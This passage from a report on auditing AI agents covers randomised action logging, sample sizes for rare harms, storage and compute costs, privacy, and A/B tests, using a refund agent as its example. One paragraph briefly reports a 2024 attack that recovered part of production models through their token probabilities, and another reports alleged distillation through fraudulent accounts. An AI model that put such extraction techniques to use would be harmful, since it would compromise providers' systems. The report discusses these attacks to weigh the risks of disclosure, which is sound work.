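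*SaVeR* (2024) limits the total harm with a running budget. The system explores while its safety record, minus an allowance for uncertainty, stays above a set share of what the ordinary policy would achieve, and returns to the ordinary policy when the budget runs out. At the refund desk, the budget would be weeks out of date because the retailer might not open a box for 41 days.

### How many decisions a rare harm needs

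Suppose a target policy always takes one action, which the randomiser takes with probability p and which causes harm at rate r. Each weighted outcome then has a variance of r/p − r². For a rare harm, r² is negligible, so the standard error over n decisions is √(r/(pn)). A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. Setting this equal to the desired half-width h and solving for n gives

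n = 1.96² × r / (p × h²)

For a harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 cases, with p = 0.01 and h = r/2, n is about 15.4 million decisions.

When h is half of r, the formula simplifies to n = 15.4/(p × r), so the auditor needs to see about 15 harms among the cases that received the action, whatever p and r are. With so few events, the exact interval is lopsided, from about 8 to 25 harms. Narrowing the interval to 10% of r on each side takes about 384 harms.

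A smaller p therefore slows data collection without reducing its cost. The action still has to occur 15.4/r times, or about 154,000 times for a harm rate of 1 in 10,000. At $6 per review, measuring a harm this rare among escalated claims would cost about $920,000.

More common harms are much easier to measure. About 770 uses of the alternative that harms 2% of people would put its harm rate between roughly 1% and 3%, and would cause about 12 extra harms. With p = 0.01, it takes 77,000 decisions to reach 770 uses. An operator that continued to a million decisions would cause 150 extra harms in total and narrow the interval to about 0.28 percentage points on each side, which is more precision than most audits need.

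If no harm occurs in m randomised cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below about 3/m. To show that a harm affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, the auditor would need 30,000 randomised cases without harm, which means three million decisions at p = 0.01.

Real systems would take very different amounts of time to collect 15.4 million decisions. The table compares the refund retailer's traffic with the traffic that Agarwal and colleagues reported for three users of Microsoft's Decision Service.

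| System | Decisions | Time to reach 15.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Refund retailer | 10,000 a year | About 1,500 years |
| Complex (articles and videos) | 35,000 a day | 14 months |
| TrackRevenue (landing pages for ads) | 200,000 a day | 11 weeks |
| MSN homepage | At least 1,000 a second | About 4 hours |

Smaller operators could pool their logs. If a hundred retailers rent the same agent and each handles 154,000 claims a year, the vendor has enough data in one year. But the pooled estimate is an average, so it can hide a high rate of harm at one retailer. If one retailer's customers were harmed at ten times the usual rate, only one or two of the roughly 17 harms in the pooled log would come from that retailer. Pooling also helps less when harms come in clusters. If a faulty update harms 50 customers in an afternoon, those harms are closer to one piece of evidence than to 50.

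An outcome model by itself barely reduces the sample size needed. Suppose it can pick out the 1% of decisions that account for 90% of the harm. Even in that group, only 0.9% of decisions go wrong, and the model can't predict which ones.

The model is far more useful for setting the probabilities. If the operator raises p to 0.1 in the risky group and leaves it at 0.01 elsewhere, the overall share of cases getting the action rises only from 1% to 1.09%, but the number of decisions needed falls from 15.4 million to 2.9 million. The estimate stays unbiased even if the model picks the wrong group, because the log records the probabilities. However, about 27 harms would occur among the cases that received the action, compared with 15. This is easier to accept if the action is the cautious one, since the agent's usual action might have harmed more of the same people.

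### Storage and computing

Storing a probability takes at most four bytes. For 15.4 million decisions with three possible actions each, that is at most about 185 megabytes, which would fit on a phone.

Token probabilities can take up far more storage. Logging the probability of each token the model wrote adds about 4 kilobytes to a 1,000-token response, or 61 gigabytes over the whole log. Logging the full distribution at every step, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per entry, adds 200 megabytes to the same response and brings the log to 3 petabytes. At $0.02 per gigabyte a month, storing the full distributions would cost about $61,000 a month, compared with a little over $1 for the chosen tokens' probabilities. Importance weights can be calculated from the chosen tokens' probabilities, so there is no reason for a rule to require the rest.

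The cost of storing contexts falls in between. Storing a 2-megabyte photograph for each claim would take 31 terabytes and cost about $600 a month. The operator could cut this by almost 90% by keeping every randomly escalated claim and a random tenth of the others, as long as it recorded each claim's chance of being kept. The estimates would lose little precision, because most of their uncertainty comes from the rare action.

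Drawing an action at random takes very little time. In a test with MSN data, Agarwal and colleagues measured an average of 0.2 milliseconds per decision, including the choice of article. Running their decision service on MSN's own servers raised processor use per request by 4.9%. The website Complex called the service over the web, and 5.9% of decisions arrived after the page had finished loading, the slowest by 8.7 seconds. Delays like these would be too long for a voice agent, though a refund agent could tolerate them.

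Estimating action probabilities by rerunning the model's reasoning is much more expensive. The table assumes each rerun reads 5,000 tokens of saved context and writes 1,000 tokens. It uses list prices from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input, output) | One rerun for each of 10,000 claims | 100 reruns for each claim |
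|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10, $0.50 | $10 | $1,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2, $10 | $200 | $20,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8, $40 | $800 | $80,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10, $50 | $1,000 | $100,000 |

For 100 reruns, discounts for repeated input would roughly halve these figures. OpenAI also charges 40% less on some models for work that can wait eight hours, as reruns usually can. For a policy such as "always refund", rerunning only until the model repeats the logged action costs about the amount in the third column. Drawing the action after the model has finished reasoning requires no reruns.

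### Less predictable products and harder debugging

A randomised agent is harder to explain to the people who work with it. A support employee may see two identical claims get different results and report a fault. Automated tests that check for a single answer will sometimes fail, so developers need a way to hold the random draw constant during testing. Customers facing a review may reopen their claims hoping for a better result, unless each claim gets only one draw.

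Good records can make debugging easier. At MSN, for example, exact replays helped Agarwal and colleagues trace one model's poor performance to a bug in the learning software. An operator that randomises without saving its seeds cannot reproduce a run that went wrong.

### Private data and exposure of the model

An agent's context can contain home addresses, photographs of people's kitchens, and angry messages from customers. To evaluate policies that depend on such details, the retailer must keep them until the outcome is known, and often for longer. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default, for safety monitoring. That is too short for a box that the retailer opens on day 41, so the retailer would need its own copy of the data, which thieves could steal.

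The auditor can answer some questions without any of this. A table of actions, probabilities and outcomes is enough to evaluate "escalate every claim", and reveals little about anyone. When a customer requests deletion, the retailer could, where the law allows, delete the chat and photographs but keep the anonymous row in such a table. Removing whole rows would hide the harm if customers who were wrongly refused were more likely to request deletion.

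Token probabilities can also reveal part of the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer of each of two small OpenAI models for under $20, using information available to ordinary customers. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make this harder. GPT-6 Astra returns no token probabilities and doesn't let customers adjust the sampling settings.

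Developers also have commercial reasons not to release detailed probabilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on its answers. Access to detailed probabilities would probably make such copying more effective, because they show which other answers the model was likely to give. Developers would strongly resist a rule that required them to release this data.

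Action probabilities from a separate randomiser, such as "approve 0.9, escalate 0.1", don't reveal a model's parameters. But if the odds depend on how suspicious a case looks to the agent, a dishonest customer who saw them could learn which stories make approval more likely. The retailer should withhold the probabilities from customers until the case is closed, and perhaps longer.

### When a simpler experiment is enough

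In an A/B test, a company splits its traffic at random between two versions and compares the results. With 10,000 refund claims, an even split between approval and escalation measures the difference in wrongful payments with a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.27 for the log with a 0.1 chance of escalation. The even split is somewhat more precise, but it sends 5,000 claims to employees instead of 1,000. A test that escalates only a tenth of the claims is the same experiment as the log, and the company doesn't need to record a probability for each claim because they are all equal.

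For a single question, then, the A/B test is usually the better choice. Douglas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a known target policy that always takes the same action in the same context: no method is better than running it. A test also suits a new agent that may act differently at every step of a long conversation, because each of its runs counts in full, whereas an old agent's log might contain no matching runs. If the question is only what a new model would write, generating fresh responses from it is cheaper than either method.

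The log becomes more valuable as questions accumulate. Complex used its log to test other learning methods and settings, and found better ones without another live experiment. Agarwal and colleagues say that a log can evaluate a billion policies with the data needed for 21 A/B tests. That figure appears to be the natural logarithm of a billion, 20.7, and it leaves out the extra data needed when some actions are taken rarely. In their error bounds, the data needed for a log grows with 1/ε, where ε is the smallest probability of any action, while the data needed for separate tests grows with the number of policies. If ε is 0.01, separate tests need less data until there are roughly 100 policies to compare. If ε is 0.1, the log needs less data after about ten. These are worst-case bounds, so the actual thresholds will vary, but a log may not be more efficient for an auditor with three questions.

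An operator could also randomise a small share of its traffic heavily instead of randomising all of it slightly. Suppose each run has three decisions with two options each. If the agent takes the alternative 1% of the time at every decision, only one run in a million contains all three alternatives. If the operator instead sets aside 2% of runs and tosses a fair coin at each decision in them, one run in 400 contains all three. Both designs use three alternative actions per 100 runs, and they are equally precise about the alternative at a single decision.

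Setting aside 2% of runs for randomising also keeps the other 98% predictable, and the operator needs to store detailed contexts only for the 2%. If the operator sets aside whole customers instead of individual runs, it can follow them for months to look for slow effects. The same few people then bear the burden repeatedly, which strengthens the case for asking their permission and paying them.

Occasionally an ordinary log is enough to evaluate a new policy without randomising. Microsoft's cloud service used to wait ten minutes before giving up on an unresponsive machine, so its records showed whether each machine would have recovered within any shorter wait. From these records, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate that a better choice of waiting times would save 19% of the wasted time. Once a new policy gives up after two minutes, though, the records no longer show which machines would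 have recovered in the third, so further improvements need randomisation.
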